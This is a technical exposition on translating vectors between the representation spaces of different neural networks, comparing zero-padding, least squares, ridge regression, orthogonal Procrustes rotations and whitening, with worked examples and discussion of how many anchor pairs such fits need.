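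Ricci and colleagues study a practical case in which a search system has stored a large collection of images or captions as vectors from an old model, and its operators want to use queries from a newer model without recomputing the collection. Translating from SigLIP2 to an older CLIP model reduces 1,152 dimensions to 512. They show that the 640 surplus coordinates don't affect the search, because the stored vectors are padded with zeros in those positions. The translated query usually has a smaller norm than the original, but as with a classifier without biases, this doesn't change the ranking.

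Q₁ is again UVᵀ, with U and V taken from the thin decomposition. The rows of Q₂ can be any orthonormal set perpendicular to the rows of Q₁. The choice doesn't matter because the output of Q₂ never reaches the decoder.

Whichever space is the source, though, UVᵀ is unique only if M has as many nonzero singular values as the smaller space has dimensions. With K centred anchors, M has at most K − 1 nonzero singular values. If 300 anchors link spaces of 384 and 768 dimensions, they leave at least 85 directions of the smaller space unmatched, and a standard solver pairs these with arbitrary directions of the larger one. The arbitrary pairings don't affect the fit on the anchors, but they can add errors on new inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* keeps only the matched directions, so the unmatched part of a vector is mapped to zero.

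### Why padding can miss a perfect map

For a larger source, the padded fit has a less obvious flaw. Its error has two parts:

Σ‖(y, 0) − Qx‖² = Σ‖y − Q₁x‖² + Σ‖Q₂x‖²

The first part is the translation error. The second penalises whatever lands in the discarded coordinates, even though nobody will use them. Since Q preserves length, ‖Q₂x‖² = ‖x‖² − ‖Q₁x‖². Substituting this and expanding the first part gives

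padded error = Σ‖y‖² + Σ‖x‖² − 2 Σ y·Q₁x

translation error = Σ‖y‖² + Σ‖Q₁x‖² − 2 Σ y·Q₁x

The padded error and the translation error differ only in the middle term. In the padded error this term is constant, so the best Q₁ maximises Σ y·Q₁x, which UVᵀ does. In the translation error it depends on which source directions Q₁ keeps. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) uses a constant middle term to derive the square solution, which is correct because a square rotation keeps every source direction.

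Padding therefore favours source directions with a lot of variation, because discarding them adds a lot to the error. If the source varied equally in every direction, Σ‖Q₁x‖² would be the same for every Q₁ and the two problems would have the same solution. Standard scaling doesn't achieve this, because it only equalises the variance of individual features. When features are correlated, some combinations of them still vary much more than others.

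A 3-to-2 example shows how much damage zero-padding can do. The source has three standardised features. x₁ is uncorrelated with the other two, and x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.75. The target consists of exact copies of x₁ and x₂. Keeping the first two source features and dropping the third gives a perfect map, which is among the candidates because its rows are orthonormal.

In this example, zero-padding doesn't give the correct map, which sends (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₁, x₂). Divided by the number of anchors, M has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0.75). These rows are perpendicular, so UVᵀ rescales each to length one, giving (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). The second target feature is then predicted as 0.8x₂ + 0.6x₃ instead of x₂. As a result, (1, 1, −1) goes to (1, 0.2) instead of (1, 1), and (0, −3, 4) goes to the origin instead of (0, −3).

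| Second row of Q₁ | Mean squared translation error | Mean square of the discarded coordinate | Padded error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0), the perfect map | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0.8, 0.6), the padded solution | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The perfect map scores worse because it discards x₃, which has a variance of 1, while the mixture discards a variance of only 0.28 and has a translation error of 0.22. Maiorca and colleagues' l-ortho variant would find the perfect map here, because the least-squares matrix it starts from is already that map.

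The penalty makes more sense for the purpose Williams and colleagues had in mind. They wanted a distance that is the same from network A to network B as from B to A, so any variation that one network has and the other lacks should count as a difference. Someone translating into a smaller space has no reason to care about this symmetry. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) shows that one can compute the symmetric distance for networks of unequal size without padding. The squared distance is the padded error above, with the sum of M's singular values in place of Σ y·Q₁x. In the example, that is 3 + 2 − 2 × 2.25 = 0.50 per anchor.

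The unbalanced Procrustes problem is to minimise the translation error itself over matrices with orthonormal rows. It has no known closed-form solution in general. Eldén and Park (1999), in *A Procrustes problem on the Stiefel manifold*, transpose the matrices, so their unknown has orthonormal columns. They derive necessary conditions for a global minimum and necessary and sufficient conditions for a local one, but finding the solution still requires a numerical search. Bojanczyk and Lutoborski (1999), in *The Procrustes Problem for Orthogonal Stiefel Matrices*, approach a minimum through successive approximations, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) propose a newer method in *An Eigenvalue-Based Method for the Unbalanced Procrustes Problem*. Anyone who mainly wants a small translation error can drop the orthogonality constraint and use least squares or ridge regression.

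It is unclear how much this flaw matters in real networks. The classification averages of Maiorca and colleagues provide little evidence because so few of their encoders differ in size. They also stitched autoencoders with 250 and 500 latent dimensions. Across four image datasets, the orthogonal map's reconstruction errors were 0.02 to 0.06 when both autoencoders had 500 dimensions, and 0.03 to 0.09 when sizes were mixed. The affine map's errors hardly changed, going from 0.02–0.05 to 0.02–0.06. We would expect this pattern if the size difference hurts rotations more. However, the mixed-size test also used half as many anchors and averaged over all combinations of sizes, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from the penalty on discarded coordinates.

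### The zero-variance trap

Standard scaling fails if it is applied after padding. A padded feature is zero on every anchor, so its standard deviation is zero, and standardising it means computing 0/0. Most numerical software returns "not a number" (NaN) for this, and any later sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single padded feature can make the whole decomposition unusable.

The simplest fix is to standardise the real features first and append the zeros afterwards. Setting the divisor of every padded feature to 1 gives the same result. A tiny positive divisor is also safe for padded features because they stay at zero on new inputs, though it is risky for real features.

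Maiorca and colleagues describe padding before scaling but don't say what they divide the padded features by. Their mixed-size experiments produced ordinary scores, so their software must avoid dividing by zero. Anyone reimplementing the method from the description needs to add a safeguard against this. Dividing the whole matrix by its norm, as in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence*, avoids the problem because the norm is zero only if every activation is zero.

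Padding the source can also make least squares fail. Some programs solve it by inverting XᵀX, where the rows of X are the source anchors. The padding adds rows of zeros to XᵀX, which then has no inverse. Least squares doesn't need equal dimensions, so it is better not to pad.

### Reducing both spaces by principal components

Williams and colleagues offer principal component analysis as an alternative to padding. One keeps the first p principal directions of each network's anchors, with p no larger than the smaller dimension, and describes every vector by its p coordinates along them. A square p × p rotation R then links the two descriptions. If the columns of P_X and P_Y hold the chosen directions, the complete translation is

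ŷ = P_Y R P_Xᵀ x

The weakness is that each space's directions are chosen without using data from the other space. A direction with little variation may still carry something that both networks represent, and once removed it can't influence R. In the 3-to-2 example, the two source directions with the most variation are (x₂ + x₃)/√2 and x₁. Reducing the source to these directions predicts x₂ as 0.71x₂ + 0.71x₃, with a mean squared error of 0.28, slightly worse than padding's 0.22.

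If the source is the smaller space and p equals d_X, padding fits the anchors at least as well as reducing both spaces to p dimensions, because the complete map P_Y R P_Xᵀ has orthonormal columns and is therefore one of the maps the padded fit optimizes over. Padding may not do as well on new inputs. With few anchors, estimates for directions that vary little are mostly noise, and dropping them may help, but dropping too many directions can make the translation less effective. In one test in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, a steering vector from a language model changed the object that a vision–language model reported in a photograph 87% of the time with a full-rank rotation, but 74% with one of rank 300.

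Whitening the principal components can also remove the bias towards wide directions. It divides each component by its standard deviation, so that the anchors vary equally in every direction. The padded problem and the unbalanced one then become the same. In the 3-to-2 example, whitening both spaces, fitting the rotation and undoing the target's whitening gives the perfect map. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* found that this procedure made rotations between language models almost as good as ridge regression at steering.

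Full whitening requires more anchors than dimensions, and it magnifies directions in which the anchors barely vary, along with any noise in them. Williams and colleagues describe partial whitening, a compromise in which a number α between 0 and 1 controls the strength. At α = 1 the vectors are only centred, and at α = 0 they are fully whitened.

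## Solving for the map: least squares, ridge and rotation

Every closed-form fit uses only a few sums over the centered anchors. These include the cross-covariance M = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ from the previous section, which measures how each target feature varies with each source feature, and C_X = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, which does the same for pairs of source features. Centering makes the best intercept zero, so only the matrix is left to find.

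### Least squares

The least-squares matrix minimises E(T) = Σ‖yᵢ − Txᵢ‖². Adding a small matrix D to T changes the error by

−2 Σ (yᵢ − Txᵢ)·Dxᵢ + Σ‖Dxᵢ‖²

At a minimum the first term must be zero for every D, which requires Σ (yᵢ − Txᵢ)xᵢᵀ = 0, or

TC_X = M

These are the normal equations. When they hold, the remaining errors are uncorrelated with every source feature. The second term is never negative, so any solution is a global minimum. If C_X has an inverse, the solution is T = MC_X⁻¹.

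With too few anchors C_X has no inverse, and its principal directions p₁, p₂, … show why. Let cⱼ be the sum of the squared anchor coordinates along pⱼ. Applying both sides of the normal equations to pⱼ gives

cⱼ Tpⱼ = Mpⱼ

If cⱼ is positive, this equation determines Tpⱼ. If cⱼ is zero, no anchor has a component along pⱼ, so both sides are zero and Tpⱼ can be anything. The squared entries of T add up to Σ‖Tpⱼ‖², so the minimum-norm solution sets Tpⱼ to zero whenever cⱼ is zero. This solution is T = MC_X⁺, where the pseudo-inverse C_X⁺ replaces each positive cⱼ with 1/cⱼ and keeps the zeros.

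A small positive cⱼ is more dangerous than a zero, because dividing by it magnifies any noise in Mpⱼ. The resulting error depends heavily on the number of anchors.

### Ridge regression

Ridge adds λ‖T‖² to the error, where ‖T‖² is the sum of T's squared entries. The same argument gives T(C_X + λI) = M, so

T = M(C_X + λI)⁻¹

The inverse exists for any positive λ. Along each principal direction pⱼ, Tpⱼ = Mpⱼ/(cⱼ + λ), which is the least-squares result multiplied by cⱼ/(cⱼ + λ). With λ = 1, a direction with cⱼ = 99 keeps 99% of its least-squares response, while one with cⱼ = 0.01 keeps 1%. As λ goes to zero, ridge approaches the minimum-norm solution.

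This shrinkage pulls predictions towards the target mean. *Inter-Model Semantic Hub* (Fatehi, 2026) corrects for it when mapping a DNA model's vector for a gene to a language model's vector for the gene's name and description. After a ridge fit on 8,319 genes, Fatehi stretches each prediction until its distance from the target mean equals the average distance among those genes. The stretch differs from input to input, so the complete map is not affine.

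Ridge also has a dual form. If the rows of X and Y are the source and target anchors,

T = Yᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹X

This is the same matrix, because X(XᵀX + λI) = (XXᵀ + λI)X. The matrix to invert has one row per anchor instead of one per source feature, which reduces computation when there are fewer anchors than source features.

### Setting λ

No value of λ suits every network, because its effect depends on the sizes of the cⱼ. The usual solution is to fit a map for each of several values on part of the anchors and keep the value whose map best predicts the rest. Fatehi tried nine values with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the genes into five groups and computes R² on each group using a map fitted on the other four.

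*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* sets the ridge penalty λ to λ₀ times the average squared length of the source anchors, so that one range of λ₀ suits networks with different widths and activation sizes. For maps between language models, the researchers searched λ₀ from 0.001 to 10 and chose the value that gave the highest cosine similarity on held-out words. They kept words with the same stem on the same side of the split, because close relatives of the held-out words in the fitting set could make a light penalty look better than it is.

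The choice of score affects which λ is selected. Cosine similarity ignores length, so using it can lead to a heavy penalty that makes the predictions too short and lowers R². This does no harm in steering experiments that keep only the direction of the translated vector, but R² is the safer score for a decoder that is sensitive to length. Trying many values of λ takes little compute with either score, because all the cⱼ and pⱼ come from a single decomposition of C_X and a new λ changes only the divisors.

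### The variant that gradient descent fits

Maiorca and colleagues describe their method in general as having closed-form solutions, but they fit the "affine" variant by gradient descent. On standardised anchors, "affine" and "linear" have the same minimum, yet "affine" scored higher on all nine classification tasks.

Early stopping may explain the gap. Starting from T = 0 with step size a, gradient descent on E reaches, after t steps,

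Tpⱼ = [1 − (1 − 2acⱼ)ᵗ] × the least-squares result

Directions with large cⱼ converge quickly, while those with small cⱼ barely move, much as under ridge. Maiorca and colleagues used about as many anchors as dimensions, where plain least squares is most sensitive to noise. If their training stopped before the directions with small cⱼ converged, their "affine" map was in effect a regularised fit. They didn't test this. The natural closed-form comparison would be a ridge fit with a tuned λ.

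### Orthogonal Procrustes

The derivation of the best rotation is simplest for spaces of equal size. Because a rotation R preserves length, its squared error on the anchors is

Σ‖yᵢ − Rxᵢ‖² = Σ‖yᵢ‖² + Σ‖xᵢ‖² − 2 Σ yᵢ·Rxᵢ

Only the last sum depends on R, so the best rotation makes it as large as possible. Written out pair by pair, the singular value decomposition is M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where uⱼ and vⱼ are the columns of U and V. Substituting this gives

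Σ yᵢ·Rxᵢ = σ₁(u₁·Rv₁) + σ₂(u₂·Rv₂) + …

Both uⱼ and Rvⱼ have length one, so their dot product is at most 1, and the sum is at most σ₁ + σ₂ + …. It reaches that limit when Rvⱼ = uⱼ for every j, which means R = UVᵀ. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2015) gives a similar argument and credits the solution to Schönemann's doctoral thesis. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (2018) points out that most other constraints on the matrix lead to no such formula.

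If some σⱼ is zero, the corresponding dot product doesn't affect the error, so the solution is unique only if M has full rank. *LDLE* (2021), a paper on dimension reduction, states the same condition.

UVᵀ may include a reflection. *Heterogeneous Sheaf Neural Networks* (2024) gives a correction that removes it by reversing the sign of the uⱼ with the smallest singular value. This raises the squared error by four times that singular value. There is no reason to remove reflections when translating between networks, since swapping two neurons is itself a reflection.

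The rotation fitted from target to source is also the inverse of the one fitted from source to target. Exchanging source and target turns M into Mᵀ and the solution from UVᵀ into VUᵀ, so a vector translated there and back returns unchanged. Least squares lacks this property. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.5, the best slope is 0.5 in each direction, and a round trip returns a quarter of the original value.

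A rotation can beat least squares on new inputs. In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) retrained a film recommender on successive months of ratings and mapped each new set of film vectors to the first. The rotation beat the least-squares linear map at finding similar films and at predicting genres with classifiers trained on the first set.

Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, got mixed results. They used a collection of 500 people with ten photographs each, fitted all three maps between face-recognition networks on 70% of the people, and tested them on the rest. The table gives the share of test photographs whose nearest neighbour, after translation, showed the same person.

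| Networks | Rotation | Least squares | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace → AdaFace | 98.5% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| AdaFace → KPRPE | 78.0% | 83.7% | 81.5% |
| KPRPE → MagFace | 76.7% | 82.3% | 73.4% |

Without a map, fewer than 1% of matches were correct. On a sample of 52,875 photographs of 10,575 people, all three methods scored at least 99.8% on these pairs and differed by about 0.01 percentage points. In the last row, ridge scored nine points lower than least squares. This suggests a poorly chosen penalty, because a λ close to zero would have reproduced the least-squares map.

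### The nearest orthogonal matrix is a different map

The "l-ortho" variant replaces the least-squares matrix T with the nearest orthogonal matrix, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. This is the Procrustes problem with T in place of M. Since M = TC_X, using T leaves out C_X and so weights every source direction equally, however little the anchors vary along it. The two problems give the same rotation if the source varies equally in all directions, or if T is already a rotation times a positive constant.

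An example with four anchors shows how much the solutions can differ. Its features have unequal spreads, and correlated features cause the same kind of imbalance even after standard scaling.

| Source anchor | Target anchor |
|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| (0, −1) | (−1.5, −1) |

Least squares fits these exactly with the map T that sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + 1.5x₂, x₂). M has the rows (8, 3) and (0, 2), so for a clockwise turn by θ, the sum to maximise is 10 cos θ + 3 sin θ. This peaks where tan θ = 0.3, at 16.7°. For the nearest orthogonal matrix to T, the corresponding sum is 2 cos θ + 1.5 sin θ, which peaks at 36.9°.

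| Map | Squared error on the four anchors |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 |
| Best rotation (16.7°) | 3.62 |
| No map at all | 4.50 |
| Nearest orthogonal matrix to least squares (36.9°) | 4.90 |

The shortcut does worse here than leaving the source vectors alone. Two anchors on the wide axis were already in the right place, but the shortcut rotates them by 37° to bring the narrow axis closer to its target. This may partly explain why "l-ortho" scored much lower than "ortho" on TREC with standard scaling, though noise in the least-squares matrix could have the same effect.

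### Adding one scale factor

A rotation can't correct a difference in overall size, but multiplying it by a single number s can. The error is then

Σ‖yᵢ − sRxᵢ‖² = Σ‖yᵢ‖² + s² Σ‖xᵢ‖² − 2s Σ yᵢ·Rxᵢ

For any positive s, the best R is still UVᵀ, which makes the last sum equal to Σσⱼ. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s = Σσⱼ / Σ‖xᵢ‖²

In the four-anchor example, s is 10.44/10 = 1.044, and the error falls from 3.62 to 3.60. If the source space is larger than the target space, the denominator should be Σ‖UVᵀxᵢ‖², because the map discards part of each source vector.

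Fatehi tests a rotation with a different scale, √(Σ‖yᵢ‖² / Σ‖xᵢ‖²), which gives the translated anchors the same total spread as the target's. In the example this is 1.20, and the error rises to 3.86. In general, let

ρ = Σσⱼ / √(Σ‖xᵢ‖² Σ‖yᵢ‖²)

The number ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the rotated source agrees with the target. The error-minimising scale is ρ times the spread-matching scale. On the anchors, the error-minimising scale gives an R² of ρ², while the spread-matching scale gives 2ρ − 1. At ρ = 0.8 these are 0.64 and 0.60, but at ρ = 0.4 they are 0.16 and −0.20.

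After standard scaling, two spaces of equal size have the same total spread, so a plain rotation is the spread-matching map. Its R² on the anchors is negative whenever ρ is below one half, even if the translated directions are informative. From 384 dimensions to 768, the spread-matching scale is √2, which brings the rotated vectors up to the typical length in the larger space. A length-sensitive decoder may work better with this scale despite the larger squared error.

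### From ridge to rotation

As λ grows, C_X matters less in the ridge formula, and λT approaches M. The Procrustes rotation is the orthogonal factor of M, so it keeps M's pairs of singular vectors and replaces every singular value with 1. Taking the nearest orthogonal matrix to a ridge solution therefore gives "l-ortho" when λ is close to zero and "ortho" when λ is very large. In the four-anchor example, the angle falls from 36.9° to 23.2° at λ = 8 and approaches 16.7° as λ grows further.

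In the heavy-penalty limit, the ridge map scales each vⱼ by σⱼ/λ, so the pairs of directions that vary most together dominate the output. It therefore does not become a rotation, which would weight every pair equally. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, cross-validation chose penalties near this limit for maps from image classifiers to language models, and for those maps the rotation kept 85% of ridge's steering effect.

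### Whitening, rotating and recolouring

A rotation can also use information about how each space varies if one whitens both spaces first, as in the previous section. With C_Y = Σ yᵢyᵢᵀ, whitening replaces x with C_X^(−1/2) x and y with C_Y^(−1/2) y. If R is the Procrustes rotation between the whitened anchors, the complete map is

T = C_Y^(1/2) R C_X^(−1/2)

The multiplication by C_Y^(1/2) is the recolouring step, which restores the target's own pattern of variation.

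The map's relation to least squares is simple. Let r₁, r₂, … be the singular values of the whitened cross-covariance C_Y^(−1/2) M C_X^(−1/2). They lie between 0 and 1 and are the correlations between matched directions in the two spaces. Writing this matrix as A diag(rⱼ) Bᵀ gives R = ABᵀ and

least squares = C_Y^(1/2) A diag(rⱼ) Bᵀ C_X^(−1/2)

whiten–rotate–recolour = C_Y^(1/2) A Bᵀ C_X^(−1/2)

Least squares multiplies each matched direction by its correlation, so it shrinks the directions that the source predicts poorly. The whitened rotation replaces every correlation with 1, so its output has the target's full spread. For a single matched direction with correlation rⱼ, the anchor R² is rⱼ² with least squares and 2rⱼ − 1 with the whitened rotation. If the target is an exact, invertible linear function of the source, all the correlations are 1 and the two maps are identical. In the four-anchor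 example, both have zero error.

Whitening with few anchors magnifies noise, so *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* first blends each covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix that has the same average variance. The identity term has weight η, which the researchers chose on held-out words. At η = 1 the covariances drop out and a plain rotation remains, while values near 0 whiten almost fully.

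The maps were tested by steering language models towards particular words, which also changes the probabilities of other words. The measure was the rank correlation between the side effects of a translated vector and those of the receiving model's own vector. In late layers, the correlation was 0.72 with a plain rotation, 0.77 with the whitened rotation and 0.78 with ridge. At mid-depth, it was 0.78, 0.84 and 0.85 respectively.

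The researchers conclude that ridge's advantage comes from rescaling axes, not from shear. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that each model's own covariance, together with one rotation, accounts for most of ridge's advantage. This doesn't rule out shear, because a whitened rotation can itself produce one. The exact map in the four-anchor example is a shear, and whitening, rotating and recolouring finds it.

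### Directions that the anchors never show

Unconstrained maps fitted by ridge or minimum-norm least squares send directions absent from the anchors to zero, but a rotation doesn't. *Fair Fact-Checking* proves this for RoSh, its shift and rotation from other languages to English inside a single language model. Suppose a centred vector h is perpendicular to every source anchor. The dual form of ridge multiplies h by X first, and Xh is zero, so Th = 0 for every positive λ. The minimum-norm least-squares map also sends h to zero. A rotation is invertible, so it can't send any nonzero vector to zero.

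Suppose the anchors all lie in the plane x₃ = 0, and the target is the source after a quarter turn in that plane. Minimum-norm least squares sends (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (−x₂, x₁, 0). A rotation sends it to (−x₂, x₁, x₃) or (−x₂, x₁, −x₃), which fit the anchors equally well. The rotation keeps the third coordinate but may give it the wrong sign.

A rotation can therefore preserve information without translating it accurately. If it places the unseen part of a vector in an arbitrary direction, the squared error is larger on average than if the map had deleted that part. The proposition is a reason to prefer rotation only where a later step can use what the rotation preserves.

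The RoSh study fitted its maps on 750 claims in a 4,096-dimensional space. Once centred, these anchors span at most 749 dimensions, which leaves the other 3,347 unconstrained. The optimal rotations therefore form a family with about 5.6 million free parameters. On two models, replacing the standard solution with the member of this family closest to the identity changed the test score by less than 0.001. This choice makes sense when both sets of activations come from the same layer of one model, but it has no special meaning between unrelated networks because their coordinates don't correspond.

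The main experiment covered eight language models and seven languages besides English. The models classified 750 new claims as true or false, and AUROC (also called AUC) measured how well they separated true claims from false ones.

| Change to the activations | Average AUROC outside English |
|---|---|
| Shift and rotation | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| None | 0.820 |
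| Ridge map | 0.786 |
| Rotation fitted on wrongly paired claims | 0.621 |

The ridge map did worse than no change. The researchers attribute most of the loss to the way ridge rescales directions within the span of the fitting activations. Ridge also deletes any part of a new activation that lies outside that span, but this can't explain much of the loss, because in the two models they checked, that part made up at most 1.7% of the activation's squared length.

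The penalty was also very light. The researchers fixed λ at 1% of the average eigenvalue of C_X, but that average includes thousands of zeros. λ was at most about 0.24% of the average nonzero eigenvalue. On the λ₀ scale above, it was between 0.0009 and 0.0024, near or below the bottom of the range searched for maps between language models. The study shows that a rotation beats a lightly penalised linear map when anchors are few, but not whether it would beat ridge with a well-chosen λ.

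### Computing cost

For two spaces of d dimensions, computing M or C_X takes about Kd² multiplications. Solving the normal equations or decomposing M takes a multiple of d³, and the decomposition is slower. With d = 4,096, d³ is about 69 billion, which is manageable on an ordinary computer. With K = 750 anchors, the dual form of ridge reduces the main work to about K²d multiplications, or 2.3 billion.

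Numerical precision can matter more than speed. If the anchors' spread along the widest direction is 10,000 times that along the narrowest, the corresponding cⱼ differ by a factor of 100 million, a range too wide for 32-bit arithmetic to handle reliably. Fatehi therefore computes the fit in 64-bit arithmetic. Another way to limit the problem is to decompose X directly, because forming C_X squares the ratio.

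Applying the map takes d² multiplications per vector, or 17 million for d = 4,096. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion multiplications to process one token, so applying the map once adds about 0.24%. RoSh applies its map at no more than three layers, and only at the token position where the answer begins.

Collecting activations and choosing layers can easily take more computation than solving for the map. For each language on Mistral-7B, the RoSh search added one layer at a time and fitted 39 candidate maps. Testing every combination of three layers would have required 364. Scoring each candidate also required running the model on held-back fitting claims.

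## How many anchors are needed and how to choose them

Adding anchors can make a plain least-squares map worse. Maiorca plots accuracy against the number of anchors for image encoders and classifiers on CIFAR-100, using its 100 fine-grained classes. From about 300 anchors on, the rotation has the highest median accuracy. The accuracy of the least-squares map drops sharply at about 700 to 800 anchors and then recovers.

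Maiorca and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it occurs about where regression theory predicts one. Error in linear regression peaks when there are about as many samples as dimensions, and five of the seven image encoders they list produce 768 numbers per image. Only the source's width matters here, because least squares fits a separate regression for each target feature, with one coefficient per source feature. If the curve covers every ordered pairing of two different encoders, 30 of the 42 have a 768-dimensional source, enough to dominate the median.

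This link is an inference, but splitting the curve by source encoder would test it. If the link holds, the drop should move to about 385 anchors for the 384-dimensional encoder and to about 1,280 for the 1,280-dimensional one.

### Why more anchors can hurt

In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, Nakkiran (2019) isolated the effect in a simulation with 1,000 dimensions and a little noise. As the number of samples grew, the test error fell, rose to a peak at 1,000 samples, and then fell again.

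The cause is noise in the targets, which here means the part of a target feature that no linear function of the source can predict. With far fewer anchors than dimensions, many matrices reproduce the anchors exactly, including the noise, and the minimum-norm solution has small entries. With as many anchors as dimensions, only one matrix reproduces them exactly, and it usually has very large entries. With many more anchors than dimensions, no matrix can reproduce all the noise, so most of it averages out.

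Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the exact error for Gaussian features. Suppose a target feature is y = β·x plus noise of variance σ², where the d source features in x are independent with variance 1. The excess error is the expected squared error on new inputs minus σ², which no linear map can avoid.

With K ≥ d + 2: excess = σ²d / (K − d − 1)

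With K ≤ d − 2: excess = ‖β‖²(1 − K/d) + σ²K / (d − K − 1)

For the three values of K in between, the expected error is infinite. Centering uses up one anchor, so it moves the error peak by one anchor.

The first formula follows from the error in the fitted coefficients, which is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ times the noise. The expected squared length of this error is σ² times the sum of the d diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹, and for Gaussian features each entry averages 1/(K − d − 1). In the second formula, the first term is the signal lost in directions that the anchors don't span. As K increases toward d, this term shrinks, but the noise term grows without limit.

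With d = 768, the excess is about 24.8σ² at 800 anchors, 1.05σ² at 1,500 and 0.34σ² at 3,000. For large d, the first formula is close to σ²γ/(1 − γ) with γ = d/K, the form used in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). The excess is about σ² with two anchors per dimension and a tenth of that with about eleven per dimension, or about 45,000 anchors for a language model with 4,096 dimensions.

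The table applies this to a standardised target feature whose best linear prediction has an R² of 0.8, so σ² = 0.2 and ‖β‖² = 0.8. The ridge column uses the large-d limit of the same model with the best penalty, λ = σ²d/‖β‖² = 192.

| Anchors (d = 768) | R² on new inputs, least squares | R² on new inputs, best ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 700 | −1.36 | 0.46 |
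| 800 | −4.15 | 0.50 |
| 1,500 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 3,000 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Least squares needs 1,025 anchors to get back to the R² it had with 400.

Real activations aren't independent Gaussian features. Correlations between Gaussian source features change the excess when K is below d, but not when K is above d, because there any invertible linear change of source coordinates leaves the least-squares predictions the same. The formulas also treat the noise as independent of the source, but the part of a target feature that an affine map can't predict may be a nonlinear function of the source. Nakkiran notes that in such cases the bias can also grow with the number of samples. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) describes settings in which the peak occurs with more samples than dimensions. So the theory explains why there should be a drop near 768 anchors,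 but the size of the drop has to be measured.

### The same pattern in autoencoders

Two autoencoder experiments by Maiorca and colleagues support the same conclusion. One used 1,000 anchors to translate between spaces of 500 dimensions. The other used 500 anchors and averaged results over spaces of 250 and 500 dimensions, so for some pairs the number of anchors K equalled the dimension d. The table gives the cosine similarity between translated and true activations.

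| Dataset | Least squares, 1,000 anchors | Least squares, 500 anchors | Rotation, 1,000 anchors | Rotation, 500 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

With 1,000 anchors, least squares matches or slightly beats the rotation on every dataset. With 500, it does much worse than the rotation, and its squared error on MNIST activations rises from 0.09 to 1.00. The two experiments also use different mixes of dimensions, but that can't easily explain why only least squares got much worse.

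The "affine" variant scored 0.95 on MNIST with 500 anchors, which supports the earlier suggestion that its gradient descent stopped before reaching the least-squares minimum.

The main stitching experiments, on classifiers, also used about as many anchors as dimensions, which is the worst case for plain least squares. Maiorca and colleagues take the rotation's success as evidence that the encoders differ mostly by a rotation. But near K = d, a rotation can outperform least squares even when the true map is not a rotation, because least squares estimates its matrix so poorly. A fairer test would use several times as many anchors.

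### The condition number

The condition number of the anchor matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest nonzero one. It measures how much a fit can magnify errors. A value of 1 means the anchors cover every direction they span equally well, while a large value means they barely cover at least one of those directions.

Near-duplicate anchors raise the condition number of the anchor matrix. Ignoring centering, two anchors of length one in two dimensions, separated by a small angle θ, give a condition number of 1/tan(θ/2). If the first anchor is (1, 0), an exact fit determines the coefficient for the second axis from the small difference between the anchors, so an error of 0.1 in the second anchor's target becomes an error of 0.1/sin θ in that coefficient.

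| Angle between the anchors | Condition number | Error in the second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10° | 11.4 | 0.58 |
| 1° | 115 | 5.73 |

The same thing happens in high dimensions without obvious duplicates. Nakkiran starts with d − 1 perpendicular samples of length d and adds one random sample. Most of the new sample lies in directions the others already cover, and only a component of size about 1 points in the remaining direction. The smallest nonzero singular value falls from d to about 1, and the fit's response to the new direction has to be estimated from that small component.

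When there are fewer anchors than dimensions, adding an independent anchor lowers the smallest nonzero singular value or leaves it unchanged. Once the anchors span the space, adding another raises it or leaves it unchanged. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) uses the smallest singular value to explain where the error peaks and the shape of the error curve around the peak. With fewer anchors than source dimensions, dropping near-duplicates makes the fit more stable. With many more anchors than dimensions, near-duplicates do little harm, and dropping anchors mostly wastes data.

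### Ridge and the orthogonality constraint

Ridge addresses the problem directly by shrinking the map's response to directions that the anchors barely cover. Belkin and colleagues cite a result by Hastie and colleagues that the error curve no longer has a second descent with the best penalty. In the table above, ridge improves steadily with K and reaches an R² of 0.50 at 800 anchors, compared with −4.15 for least squares. But the penalty has to be chosen well, because a λ close to zero brings the peak back.

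A rotation avoids the peak in another way, because the Procrustes solution never inverts the anchor matrix. The rotation can send a vector in the wrong direction but can't lengthen it.

Li (2026) states in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that, without noise, the anchors determine a unique rotation if the source anchors span all d dimensions. If they span d − 1, the only choice left is whether to reflect the remaining direction. In general, if they span r dimensions, the rotation has (d − r)(d − r − 1)/2 free parameters.

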